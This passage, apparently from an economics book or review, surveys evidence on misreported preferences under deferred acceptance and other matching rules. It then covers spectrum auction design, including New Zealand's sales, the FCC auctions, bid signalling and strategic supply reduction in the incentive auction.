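Deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version in most settings, so it matters how often people misreport under the ordinary version. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reviews more than twenty years of experiments on deferred acceptance. In the first, by Chen and Sönmez, between 55 and 72 percent of students ranked honestly. Later studies range from 16 percent to over 90, so no single figure can serve as the mechanism's error rate. People consistently misreport more under the old Boston procedure than under deferred acceptance.

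Most of these subjects were undergraduates who had never encountered the procedure. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, tested medical students who had just used it to determine where they would do their residencies. Shortly after the deadline for the 2017 American medical match, 1,714 graduating students used the same procedure in an online exercise. Each competed with 49 simulated applicants for places at five imaginary hospitals. Students who matched received a gift card worth between $7.50 and $50, depending on the hospital, and those who didn't received $5. To report their preferences truthfully, students only had to list the hospitals in order of gift card value.

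Even so, 23.3 percent of the students misreported their preferences. About two-thirds of them changed the order of the hospitals, most of the rest left some off, and a few did both. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for those who ranked truthfully. Part of the gap is due to the imaginary test scores that the experimenters assigned at random, since students with low scores both earned less and misreported more often.

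The experiment probably captures something about how students behave in the actual match. Of the students who admitted to having misreported in the match, 33.0 percent also misreported in the experiment, compared with 22.6 percent of the others.

### More honesty under a rule that is not strategy-proof

Deferred acceptance can assign two students each other's favourite school. Ana likes East best, then North. Ben likes North best, then East. Cleo likes North best, then West. North gives priority to Ana, then Cleo, then Ben, while East ranks Ben above Ana. Ben and Cleo both apply to North, which holds Cleo and rejects Ben. Ben then takes East from Ana, Ana takes North from Cleo, and Cleo goes to West. Ana and Ben would both like to swap, and they are in this position only because Cleo applied to North, which gained her nothing.

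Kesten (2010), in *School Choice with Consent*, proposed asking students like Cleo to waive a priority that has no effect on their own assignment. If she agrees, the clearinghouse runs the procedure again as if she had not applied to North. Ben then gets North, Ana gets East, and Cleo still gets West. This method, known as efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, creates what economists call justified envy, because Ben gets a school that Cleo wanted and where she had priority over him. It is also not strategy-proof, although chances to gain by misreporting are hard to spot.

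Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024) ran the first laboratory test of the adjusted rule. According to Freer and colleagues, 67 percent of subjects ranked honestly under the adjusted rule, compared with 44 percent under ordinary deferred acceptance. The adjusted rule also raised the share of fully efficient assignments from 6 percent to between 44 and 80 percent, depending on how students gave consent. Subjects were more honest under the adjusted rule both in a market where nobody could gain from misreporting and in markets where some students could. When the experimenters imposed the waiver instead of asking students to consent to it, efficiency rose further but honesty fell.

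Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may be honest under the adjusted rule because it is complex. People who cannot see how to manipulate a procedure may do the natural thing and rank the options by how much they like them.

An honest ranking is weak evidence that a participant understands why honesty is the best strategy. In *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, Guillen and Veszteg (2020) reversed deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, so that the dominant strategy was to list one's preferences in reverse order and anyone who ranked honestly out of habit would get it wrong. Only 14 to 31 percent of participants behaved in a way consistent with understanding the rules. Guillen and Veszteg estimate that about half of the honesty in the ordinary versions is naive. The true share could be lower, because the reversal may also have confused people who would have understood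 the ordinary rules.

Freer and colleagues did not find the same advantage for the adjusted rule. They recruited 324 parents, who fill in these forms in real life, and 216 students. Subjects competed in groups of 18 for places at seven schools, with £55 for their first choice. Among the parents, 26 percent ranked honestly under deferred acceptance and 29 percent under the adjusted rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain in efficiency nearly disappeared too. On average, parents got a school 2.84 places down their true list under deferred acceptance and 2.74 under the adjusted rule, but 29 percent of parents had justified envy under the adjusted rule.

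Subjects in the first experiment played 20 rounds with unchanging preferences and knew everything about the market. The parents in the second ranked only once and knew only part of the market, as parents do in practice, so their results are the better guide for a city considering the adjusted rule.

Most of the parents' misreports under deferred acceptance made no difference to their assignments, and none could have helped them. Under the adjusted rule, significantly more misreports changed the outcome, and more people hurt themselves by misreporting. A low honesty rate can therefore do little harm, and a city would want to know both how often people misreport and how often it hurts them before it gave up strategy-proofness.

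### Explaining the rule

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) found in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* that teaching people the procedure hardly reduces misreporting, although it should if people misreport because they don't understand it. The researchers gave 542 people one of five descriptions, had them play ten rounds against three computerised rivals for four prizes, and then asked them 18 questions about whether and why honesty is safe.

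One group learned the usual procedure of applications and rejections and practised it on screen, and 76 percent calculated a complete outcome correctly on their first attempt. But the group scored 56 percent on the questions about honesty, about the same as people who had learned nothing about the procedure. Five of these were practical questions, such as whether it sometimes helps to rank the most valuable prize second. Over half the group got all five wrong, a worse score than guessing would have earned.

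People can therefore understand how a procedure works without realizing that it is safe to be honest in it. To realize this, they have to work out what would have happened with every other list they could have submitted. Gonczarowski and colleagues tried to spare them that work with a "menu description". It tells participants that other people's rankings determine which prizes are available to them, and that they will receive whichever of these they ranked highest. Participants cannot change which prizes are available to them, so they can do no better than rank the prizes honestly.

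This description fits the first example of deferred acceptance, in which Ben ended up at North, Ana at East and Cleo at West. Given Ben's and Cleo's lists, Ana's menu was East and West, so no list could have got her North. Her honest list got her East, which she preferred to West. Cleo's menu contained only West.

| Description | Score on questions about honesty | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 54% | 48% |
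| Usual procedure | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, with the full procedure for calculating it | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu only | 71% | 59% |

The short menu description worked best, but adding details of how to calculate the menu removed most of the benefit. The short description affected understanding much more than behaviour. People who were told nothing still ranked honestly in 48 percent of rounds, compared with about 4 percent if they had ranked at random, so here too people often ranked honestly without understanding.

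Understanding seems to increase honest ranking only above a threshold. People who scored above 75 percent on the questions ranked honestly in 83 percent of rounds, while those who scored lower did so in 46 percent, with little difference between middling and poor scorers. Among people who read the short menu description, 43 percent passed the threshold, compared with 5 percent of those who were given no details. The experimenters did not assign people to a level of understanding, so some of the gap in honest ranking may reflect other differences between careful and careless participants.

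Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2024), in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, tested the same idea on top trading cycles. One group read the traditional description, and the other read a menu description with the calculation in an optional appendix. The second group told the truth more often, but the improvement was larger among people who were good with numbers. Similarly, in the study by Gonczarowski and colleagues, readers of the short menu description scored 80 percent on the questions at Cornell University and 62 percent on Prolific, an online platform that recruits research participants. A school district that adopted menu descriptions might help the best-educated families most.

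A district could also just tell people to be honest. Gonczarowski and colleagues did not give this advice because they wanted to measure understanding rather than obedience. They report that in earlier experiments such advice increased honesty but did not make everyone honest.

### Why people misreport

Failed contingent reasoning fits these results better than it fits the Berlin auctions. Many people could run deferred acceptance correctly for one set of lists and still not see what holds for every set of lists. But under at least one rival explanation, some of these people were not mistaken.

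Suppose Ana has a 10 percent chance at a school worth 10 to her and is otherwise sure of one worth 5. An honest list is worth 5.5 to her on average, while putting the safe school first gives her a certain 5. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) propose that people are also loss-averse relative to their expectations. In a standard version of this theory, Ana compares each result with every result she might have expected. Getting 5 after expecting 10 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, and so does getting 10 after expecting 5. If a loss hurts her 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases her, these comparisons lower the value of the honest list by 0.675, to 4.825, and she does better by putting the safe school first.

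For someone like Ana, deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof, and a better explanation would not change her list. Loss aversion also fits Li's results with serial dictatorship, because people who take turns picking from the remaining prizes know exactly what they will get. This removes both the risk of disappointment and the need for contingent reasoning. In the menu experiment, however, people who understood the rule usually ranked honestly, which suggests that loss aversion is not the main cause of misreporting. Rees-Jones and Skowronek looked for a related effect by asking a random half of their medical students, just before they ranked, where they expected to match, but the question made no difference.

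Confidence affects whether people report their preferences honestly. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that students who overestimated their own reasoning ability were 8 percentage points more likely to do so than others with the same scores. Somebody who expects to get their first choice sees no reason not to ask for it. In an experiment summarised in *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, Meisner, Süer and colleagues tested this by changing people's confidence. They gave subjects either a hard or an easy test and used the scores as priorities in a serial dictatorship. Subjects who took the hard test thought they had done worse than the others, and they more often missed out on a school that went to somebody with a lower score.

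Telling people their true rank, the obvious remedy, helped top scorers who had underestimated themselves. But it increased justified envy among lower-ranked people who had been overconfident, often because they stopped ranking places honestly. An applicant who learns that she ranks low may conclude that she should aim lower, as would be sensible in most of life, but doing so doesn't help her here. Some envy remained even when subjects chose in sequence and could see which places were left.

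Distrust of the organisers explains little of the misreporting, at least among medical students. In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's survey, 97 percent trusted the clearinghouse to run the procedure honestly. Most did not trust other students to rank honestly, but those who distrusted them misreported no more than those who didn't. Students who trusted hospitals to rank applicants on merit were 5 percentage points less likely to rank honestly themselves.

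Advice had a clearer link with behaviour. After controlling for the other factors, students who had taken advice from the clearinghouse's website were 10 percentage points more likely to rank honestly, while advice from fellow students had no measurable link with honest ranking. Many students described advice that was plainly wrong. Advice was not randomly assigned, so the students who read official websites may just be more careful.

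The evidence conflicts on whether people who reason better report their preferences more honestly. Medical students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning were more honest, but in the experiment by Freer and colleagues, parents and students who scored higher on such a test were less honest. Medical students get a lot of training and advice about the match, and able ones may absorb more of it. A clever person who meets the procedure for the first time may instead look for a trick. Nearly nine in ten of Freer and colleagues' subjects passed a quiz on the rules, so few can have misreported because they didn't understand the instructions.

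### Small stakes and single attempts

People might take more care when a career or a child's school is at stake than when they can win $50. In the one comparison that varied the prizes a great deal, Li's students did about as badly with prizes twelve times as large as others had in their first round with small ones. But the larger prizes were still at most $15. Li also gave people who submitted sealed bids or lists 90 seconds to decide, while real applicants have weeks and can ask for help, though some of the help is bad.

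Repetition may make experiments understate the mistakes people make outside the laboratory. Many experiments let people play ten or twenty rounds and see the results, and some of them learn. A family usually ranks secondary schools only once per child, and a rejected applicant never sees what a different list would have led to. The first round, when people usually do worst, is therefore more informative about such decisions than the average of all rounds.

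Laboratory subjects also don't have to work out what they want. The experimenter shows them their values on the screen, usually in order, so they can report honestly by copying them. Real school applicants must first decide, for example, whether a good science department is worth a long commute. They have no ready-made list to copy, as naive subjects seem to do, and researchers can't easily tell a mistaken list from one that reflects unusual preferences.

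## Mistakes in the records of real matching systems

In some real matching systems, applicants can rank the same programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. Researchers can detect certain mistakes in these rankings without knowing what applicants wanted. Almost everyone would rather have the scholarship, so an applicant who ranks the version without it higher, or lists only that version, has almost certainly made a mistake.

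### Turning down a scholarship

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, looked for such lists in the Israeli match for graduate psychology programmes, which adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Scholarships for master's students were worth between about $2,000 and $23,000 a year, came with no conditions and counted as an honour. Programmes never saw applicants' lists. The match's organisers told applicants in every email that a false list could only hurt them, and applicants had two weeks to fill in their lists.

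In 2014 and 2015, 704 lists included the unfunded version of a programme that also offered scholarships. In 137 of them, or 19.5 percent, the applicant had left out the funded version or ranked it lower, and the two errors were about equally common. Applicants may also have made other mistakes, such as putting a safe programme above their favourite, but these can't be detected from the records.

Applicants no programme would accept were more than twice as likely to make the mistake as the rest. They may have understood the system less well, or expected rejection and paid less attention to the scholarship. To separate the two explanations, Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed Li's experiment with serial dictatorship, in which subjects drew a random priority number from 1 to 10. Those with the worst number misreported about 37 percentage points more often than those with the best, so expecting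 to do badly can cause mistakes by itself.

Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, applied the same test to 525,275 lists that applicants submitted to Hungarian universities between 2009 and 2014. Hungary charges application fees per programme, so applicants can add the state-funded version of a programme already on their list for free. Even so, 11.1 percent of the lists contained the mistake. Most applicants list only state-funded places and so cannot make it, but among those who listed at least one fee-paying place, the rate was 27 percent.

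Hungarian school-leavers with better marks and numeracy made fewer of these mistakes, but those from better-off families made more. Richer families have less reason to care about a tuition waiver, which fits the idea that people are careless when they expect their choice to matter little.

A stronger test of that idea came in 2012, when Hungary cut the number of funded places in business, law and social science by 81 percent. Among school-leavers' applications in these fields, the share with a mistake rose from 5.5 percent in 2011 to 24.7 percent in 2013, while it barely changed in other fields. Some of the rise could be due to careful applicants moving to other subjects. But even on the worst assumption about who left, Shorrer and Sóvágó calculate that the reform raised the rate by almost 10 percentage points. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024), in *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*,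 again found, using two separate methods, that people make more mistakes when waivers become harder to get.

The reform also gave applicants a possible reason to refuse state funding, because funded students now had to promise to work in Hungary for as many years as they had studied or pay the money back. However, applicants could turn down the funding after winning a place, so listing it did not bind them to these terms. Mistakes also rose about as much in law, where a Hungarian degree is of little use abroad, as in the other affected fields.

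### What applicants admit

Researchers can also ask applicants whether they misreported. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) reports a 2012 survey of 579 American medical students, taken after they had submitted their lists for the residency match but before they knew the results. Seventeen percent said that their list did not show their true preferences. Only 5 percent said they had done this for strategic reasons, and two people thought they had made a mistake. Most of the others gave other reasons, often a partner, family or location. Some may have meant only that they would have chosen differently if they had nobody else to consider, in which case their lists were honest.

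The 5 percent is therefore a better measure of confusion than the 17 percent, but it may be too low. After the 2015 Israeli match, Hassidim and colleagues telephoned applicants and compared their answers with the lists they had submitted. Of 53 people who had made the scholarship mistake, only 29 admitted it. False confessions were rare, at 12 out of 230. People who explained the mistake most often said their chances had been slim or they had wanted to improve them. The 23 percent of medical students who misreported in the later online exercise had no family to consider, but they also had much less at stake.

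### How much the mistakes matter

A mistake does no harm if the applicant would not have got the place anyway. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, argue that mistakes are usually harmless in this way. They studied university admissions in the Australian state of Victoria in 2007, where many courses offered both full-fee places and places at about half the price. Among applicants who still had room on their lists, 1,009 listed a full-fee place but not the cheaper place on the same course. Correcting their lists would have changed the result for at least 14 of them and at most 201.

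The range is wide because nobody knows where applicants would have ranked the option they left out. Suppose Ana lists programme A first and programme B without a scholarship second, leaves out B with a scholarship, and gets into A. If she would have ranked B with a scholarship just above B without one, leaving it out made no difference. But she lost her favourite option if she would have ranked it above A and her marks were good enough to get it. Researchers calculate the loss under both assumptions.

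| Match | Lists with the mistake | Share of all lists studied | Share of lists that could contain it | Share of mistakes that cost the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, psychology | 137 | 7% | 19.5% | 2–8% |
| Hungary, everyone | 58,178 | 11% | 27% | 12–19% |
| Hungary, school-leavers only | 15,653 | 6% | 17% | 4–9% |
| Victoria | 1,009 | 4% | 34% | 1–20% |

In every row, at least four out of five mistakes were harmless. The Hungarian figure for all applicants may also be too high, because some older applicants may have used up their right to free tuition, in which case listing only fee-paying places was not a mistake. The figure for school-leavers avoids this problem and is within the Australian range.

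But even a small share of applicants can be many people. In Hungary, between 7,000 and 11,000 applicants lost something over six years, while in Israel only three to ten people lost a scholarship. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, put the average loss in Hungary at $6,600, about twice the estimate in their earlier draft. The annual minimum wage there was about $4,000 in 2013.

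Both sides think that applicants tend to leave out places they do not expect to get. They disagree about how well applicants judge their chances, and the Australian records contain direct evidence on this. Applicants there submit a first list in September, learn their exam score in December and can then revise the list. After the scores came out, they left out more of the cheaper places than before, but fewer of those they could have got. Applicants who scored better than expected were especially likely to correct an omission that would have lost them a cheaper place. Artemov and colleagues also looked for signs that applicants were trying to manipulate the system by removing ambitious choices from the top of their lists, and found none.

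Hungarian school-leavers have to submit their lists in February, before their final exams. In July, once they know their results, they can reorder or delete entries but not add any. Somebody who left out the funded place in February and then did unexpectedly well cannot add it. This probably explains some of the costly mistakes, though not those of older applicants who already had their results.

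Harmless mistakes can still mislead anyone who uses the lists to find out what people want. If applicants leave out popular universities because they expect a rejection, those universities look less popular than they are. Artemov and colleagues simulated a policy that favours disadvantaged applicants and found that a researcher who took every list at face value would underestimate how much the policy helped those applicants. It was safer to assume only that each applicant had got the place they liked best among those open to them.

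One person's mistake can also benefit somebody else. Shorrer and Sóvágó traced 2,013 tuition waivers that Hungarian applicants had certainly lost through their own mistakes. In 663 cases, the waiver went to somebody who would not otherwise have got into university. The people who gained were on average poorer than those who made the mistakes.

The government could produce a similar effect on purpose. Biró (2025), in *The large core of college admission markets*, simulated Hungarian admissions with the fee-paying option ranked above the scholarship one on applicants' lists, the same reversal that counts as a mistake when applicants make it themselves. Universities could then admit 1.9 percent more students, and those who gained were more often poor or from rural areas than those who lost. However, such a rule would punish applicants for showing they are willing to pay, so some would have a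 reason to list only funded places.

### How Boston's old rule punished honest families

People in Israel and Hungary lost scholarships by misreporting their preferences, whereas Boston's old school assignment rule could give families a worse assignment because they had ranked schools honestly. Economists call this rule immediate acceptance because schools permanently filled seats from first choices before considering second choices.

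Suppose three schools, North, East and West, have one seat each, and Ana, Ben and Cleo all prefer North, then East, then West. Cleo has the highest priority at North, and Ana has priority over Ben at East. If all three families submit honest lists, Cleo gets North in the first round. Ana then gets East, and Ben gets West.

If Ben's parents realise that he has no chance at North, they can do better by listing East first. He then gets the seat in the first round, because nobody else has listed East first. East is full by the time it considers Ana, so she goes to West. Her priority at East would have protected her only if her parents had also listed it first.

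Ana has in effect lost her priority at East to Ben, as Pathak and Sönmez's model of sincere and strategic families predicts. The children end up where deferred acceptance would put them if East ranked Ben above Ana. With the real priorities, deferred acceptance gives Ana the place at East however Ben's parents rank the schools, so his family has a reason to defend the old rule.

*Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* (Rees-Jones and Shorrer, 2023), a review of the field, describes how criticism of Boston's school assignment rule reached the city. In 2003, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez published an analysis of the rule, which Minneapolis and Lee County, Florida, also used at the time. The publicity led economists and school districts to work together. When economists examined Boston's records, they found that some families clearly took account of which schools would fill up, while others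 did not. Many children left without a place could have got one if their families had ranked schools more strategically.

Boston switched to deferred acceptance in 2005. Hermstrüwer (2019) writes in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* that many other districts, including Chicago and Cleveland, later gave up rules like Boston's old ones, and that England banned them in 2007. He expects the families who benefit from such rules to be mostly well-off. Rees-Jones and Shorrer say only that the unfairness would be worse if privileged families were better strategists.

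Pathak and Sönmez's model does not include families who misreport even when honesty is best. The Israeli lists show that such people exist, and Hassidim and colleagues point out that economists usually leave them out when estimating the benefits of replacing immediate acceptance. After the change, Ana's family can safely rank schools honestly. But if they keep putting a safe school first, as they learned to do under the old rule, she can still miss out on a better place.

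### Advice, cutoffs and information about chances

The Israeli match tried to prevent mistakes by showing an on-screen alert to applicants who ranked one version of a programme without the other. Sixty-eight people still left out the version with the scholarship. There was no comparable group without the alert, so nobody knows how many mistakes it prevented.

By 2019, school authorities in Washington and Chicago were advising families to list schools in their true order of preference. Hermstrüwer tested this kind of advice in the laboratory. Under deferred acceptance, about 30 percent of assignments were stable when participants received only the rules, 100 percent when they received only the advice, and 87.5 percent when they received both. Under immediate acceptance, telling each participant the best strategy for their own situation did not make them follow it more often. A strategy-proof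 rule lets a city give everyone the same short piece of advice. Rees-Jones and Shorrer consider this one of the rule's main advantages, even if some people ignore the advice.

How a system presents its results may also affect how often applicants make mistakes. Hungary gives each applicant a score and publishes the lowest score that got into each programme. Applicants can check that they received the highest choice on their list whose cutoff they passed, and they can see that the order of their list does not change their score. About 10 percent of the Israeli lists that could contain the mistake ranked the scholarship below the unfunded place, compared with two or three percent in Hungary. Shorrer and Sóvágó attribute this difference to the cutoffs, though the two countries differ in many other ways. The cutoffs did not stop Hungarians from leaving the funded place off their lists, which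 was by far their more common mistake.

In a field experiment in Mexico City, Bobba and Frisancho told students how well they could expect to do in the exam that determines their priority for high schools. Students who had underestimated themselves then listed more academic schools and were more likely to get into one. Bobba and Frisancho think these students changed what they wanted because they learned that academic schools suited them. Hassidim and colleagues find it more plausible that the students had wanted these schools all along, and that the information corrected their mistake of leaving them out because they expected a rejection.

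Shorrer and Sóvágó recommend telling applicants their priority before they submit their lists. A growing number of Chinese provinces do this by letting students apply after they know their exam scores. The laboratory experiment on confidence in the previous section gives a reason for caution, because some people stopped submitting honest lists once they learned that they ranked low. In Victoria, too, applicants left out more places once they knew their scores, but the score largely decided admission there, so they could judge fairly well which places were out of reach. Where schools break ties by lottery after the lists are in, an applicant with a low priority may still have a real chance, so leaving out a favourite school is more likely to lose them a place they would have got.

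## Spectrum auctions in practice

In a spectrum auction, a government sells the right to use certain radio frequencies, mostly to telephone companies. Unlike families ranking schools, these bidders can hire economists to explain the rules and look for weaknesses in them.

### New Zealand's second-price sales

New Zealand created property rights in radio spectrum in 1989 and at first sold them in sealed second-price auctions, some of which produced embarrassing prices. According to *Radio Frequency Tender 2*, a list of results from the government agency Radio Spectrum Management, BellSouth paid NZ$25.2 million for a nationwide cellular band, while Telecom paid NZ$5,000 for the adjacent band, which was almost the same width. The government put Telecom's band out to tender again in 1993, after court action. Fourteen television channels broadcast from a single hill in Queenstown sold for between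 NZ$52 and NZ$1,576 each.

The government also published the losing bids, so anyone could compare what a winner had offered with what it would pay. In the New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Bids and Regulations* (1990), the highest bid for one lot is $500,000 and the second-highest is $101,000. The third is $1,122, and three bidders offered nothing. The government accepted these zero bids as valid, so it had set no minimum price to make up for the lack of competition.

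The missing $399,000 overstates the lost revenue, because a company that has to pay its own bid will bid less. A more serious problem was that the government sold many similar lots at once in separate sealed auctions. Suppose two identical channels are for sale, and Ana, Ben and Cleo each want only one, which they value at 10, 8 and 3 respectively. If Ana bids for both, she may have to pay for a channel she can't use, so she picks one. If Ana and Ben pick the first channel and Cleo picks the second, Ana pays 8, Cleo pays nothing, and Ben gets no channel. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in each auction alone, but no bidder has a dominant strategy for the two together. Having to guess which lots others would bid for may help explain why neighbouring bands sold for such different prices.

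Economists disagree about how badly the sales went. Martin Cave writes that the second-price format led to unexpectedly low prices where there was little competition, but that people otherwise considered it a success. Crandall (1998) found that New Zealand's cellular prices were very similar to American ones after adjusting for differences in population. But many of the rights New Zealand sold were still unused several years later. In 1996, the country switched to the format the United States had introduced two years earlier.

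### Selling everything at once

The United States tried two other ways of allocating spectrum before it turned to auctions. Officials first held hearings, which could take years, to decide which applicant deserved a licence. In 1982, Congress replaced the hearings with lotteries, which drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie recount in *The Greatest Auction in History* that the companies that valued the licences most won them only by accident. Twelve years later, ownership was still fragmented, and customers could not use their phones everywhere.

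The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, opened its first auction in July 1994. The first round drew bids of over $100 million, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The FCC Auctions and the Future of Radio Spectrum Management* (1997). *Money Out of Thin Air* reports that after five days the FCC had sold ten nationwide licences for $617 million.

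In a simultaneous multiple-round auction, all licences are on sale together. In each round, companies can bid on any of them, and the highest bid on each licence becomes the starting point for the next round. If Ana and Ben are both bidding for the first of two identical channels, Ben can see its price rising and switch to the second.

A bidder who can see the others' bids would like to wait until they have finished, and if everybody waits, nobody bids. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson solved this with an activity rule, which requires bidders to be active on a set fraction of the licences they hope to win. Being active on a licence means holding the highest bid on it or making a new one. If the fraction is one half, a company that wants twelve licences has to be active on at least six in every round.

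If bidders only have to be active on a small fraction of the licences they want, they can change their plans easily, but prices can stop rising too soon. Suppose ten licences are for sale and companies want thirty between them. If each company only needs to be active on a third of what it wants, they can spread out over the ten licences without competing. The first auctions therefore started by requiring bidders to be active on 33 percent of the licences they wanted, then raised this to 67 percent and finally 100 percent. After the first auction, the FCC also weighted licences by bandwidth and population, so that a bid on a small rural licence no longer counted as much as a bid on a big-city licence.

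McAfee and colleagues say that the designers wanted simple bidding strategies that would work well for inexperienced companies. One such strategy is to switch to whichever licences are the best value at current prices, but it is not dominant. A company that wants several licences may do better by giving one up early to keep the prices of the others down.

Licences can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose two licences are worth 1 each to Ana and 3 as a pair. She may pay 2 for the first, hoping to get the second for 1. If the second then costs 2, she may as well buy it, because it raises the value of what she owns from 1 to 3. She then pays 4 for a pair worth 3. This is called the exposure problem. It is worst when licences are sold one after another. Letting bidders see both prices rise together reduces the problem but does not remove it.

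### Bids as messages

Bidders who can see each other's bids can use their own to communicate. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) describes an American auction of 1996–97 in which U.S. West and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was lot number 378. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars, but U.S. West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had seemed sure to win. McLeod understood that it was being punished for competing in Rochester, and dropped out there.

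A seller can stop companies from hiding lot numbers in their bids by making them choose from a list of preset amounts. However, bidders can signal to each other even with round numbers. Klemperer's other example is a 1999 German auction of ten blocks of spectrum. Each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10 percent. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Raising 18.18 million by 10 percent gives 20 million. T-Mobil, the only serious rival, took this as an offer to split the blocks equally at 20 million. It bid that amount on the cheaper five, and the auction ended after two rounds.

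The designers of the American auction knew that open bidding makes collusion easier, but according to McAfee and colleagues, they did not expect organised conspiracy to be a problem. Yet understanding the rules well and facing few rivals was enough for U.S. West and Mannesmann to get what they wanted without a secret agreement.

### The incentive auction

By 2010, most American households received television by cable or satellite, and phone companies wanted the frequencies that broadcasters were using. The FCC therefore planned an "incentive auction", with a reverse auction to buy out television stations and a forward auction to sell their frequencies to phone companies. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

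In the reverse auction, the FCC offered each station a price for going off the air and lowered the offers round by round. A station could leave at any time and continue broadcasting. The offer to a station was

$$\text{offer} = P \times 17.253 \times \sqrt{\text{population reached} \times \text{interference count}}$$

where *P* was a base price that started at 900 and fell for everyone. The interference count measured how many conflicts with other stations the FCC would have to avoid when it gave the station a channel. The formula paid more to stations that were probably more valuable or harder to place. The largest opening offer was $900 million.

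A station that left the auction was guaranteed a channel, but not necessarily its old one. The FCC wanted to clear the same frequencies nationwide, so it had to fit the remaining stations into fewer channels without letting them interfere with each other. Before lowering its offer to a station, the FCC used software to check whether that station could still fit alongside all those that had already left. If it couldn't, the FCC needed to buy the station, so it froze the offer and paid that price at the end.

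Suppose three stations are worth 100, 300 and 500 to their owners, Ana, Cleo and Ben, and only one channel is left. The FCC offers all three the same price, starting at 900 and falling. At 500, Ben leaves the auction and takes the channel. The other two stations no longer have a channel, so Ana and Cleo each sell for 500. The FCC has bought the two stations that were worth least to their owners, without knowing any of the values in advance.

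Checking whether a station could fit was much harder in the real auction, which Li says involved up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million conflicts between them. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and the FCC sometimes had to pause the auction. When the software ran out of time, the FCC assumed that the station could not fit and froze its price, so slow software could make the government buy stations it didn't need and pay too much for them. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) confirms that poor checking software can make the auction much more expensive and less efficient.

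The owner of a single station could ignore all of this and needed to know only what her station was worth to her. As in other clock auctions, her best strategy was to stay while the offer was above that value and leave once it fell below. Li points out that most owners lacked the computing power to check whether the software was working properly, but they didn't need it to see that bidding honestly was their best strategy.

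The FCC began in March 2016 with a target of clearing 126 MHz. It had agreed to lower that target until phone companies' bids covered the payments to stations and some other costs.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations would accept | Phone companies offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
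| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The last stage ended in March 2017. Of 2,194 eligible stations, 145 went off the air and 30 moved to less valuable frequencies. The auction left more than $7 billion for the US Treasury. The last of the remaining stations moved to their new channels in 2020.

### Owners with several stations

The argument for honest bidding assumes that each owner has only one station to sell. Suppose Ana owns both the station worth 100 and the one worth 300, while Ben still owns the one worth 500. If both bid honestly, Ana sells her stations for 500 each and gains 600. But if she withdraws the station worth 300 at the start, it takes the only channel, and the FCC has to buy the other two at the opening price of 900. Ana gains 800 on the station she sells, and Ben gains 400. The government pays 1,800 instead of 1,000 for the same number of stations, and the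 one that stays on the air is worth 300 instead of 500.

Doraszelski and colleagues, who devised this example, call the tactic strategic supply reduction. It is most profitable when the owner withholds a station that would have fetched little and sells one with a high offer. In 124 of the 202 local markets the researchers studied, at least one owner had two or more stations and so could have tried it.

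Before the auction, three private equity firms had bought 48 stations for at least $380 million. They sold 19 to the FCC, mostly at large profits, and soon afterwards sold 26 others at a loss. Doraszelski and colleagues see this as consistent with withholding, because investors who only wanted to resell their stations to the government would have tried to sell them all. But their model predicts that the firms would have sold about 19 stations with or without withholding, so the number of sales is weak evidence of their strategy.

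The main evidence is a simulation by Doraszelski and colleagues, who estimated each station's value from data on its revenue and audience. They compared an auction in which everyone bids honestly with one in which owners of several stations in a local market withhold some whenever it is profitable.

| Target | Payments if all bid honestly | Payments with withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
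| 126 MHz | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 MHz | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% |

Owners of single stations bid honestly but benefit almost as much as owners of several. At the lower target, withholding about 29 stations is enough to produce the increase. The FCC still buys mostly the same stations, so the main effect is to transfer money from taxpayers to broadcasters.

These percentages are better evidence that the rule had a weakness than of how much that weakness cost. At the 84 MHz target, the model predicts payments of $2.8 billion, but actual payments were $10.1 billion. One reason for the gap is that the model assumes every eligible station took part, when only about half did. With the actual participants, predicted payments rise to $4.8 billion, and the increase due to withholding falls to 9.8 percent. The model also leaves out owners who withhold a station in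 one city to raise prices in another, and including them would make the estimated effect larger.

Doraszelski and colleagues suggest a small rule change that could have prevented most of the damage. An owner who withholds a station would also have to withhold any of their others for which the formula gives a higher offer. Ana could no longer withhold a cheap station to sell an expensive one for more. In the simulation, this removes 71 percent of the extra payments at the lower target and 89 percent at the higher one.

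### Combinatorial clock auctions

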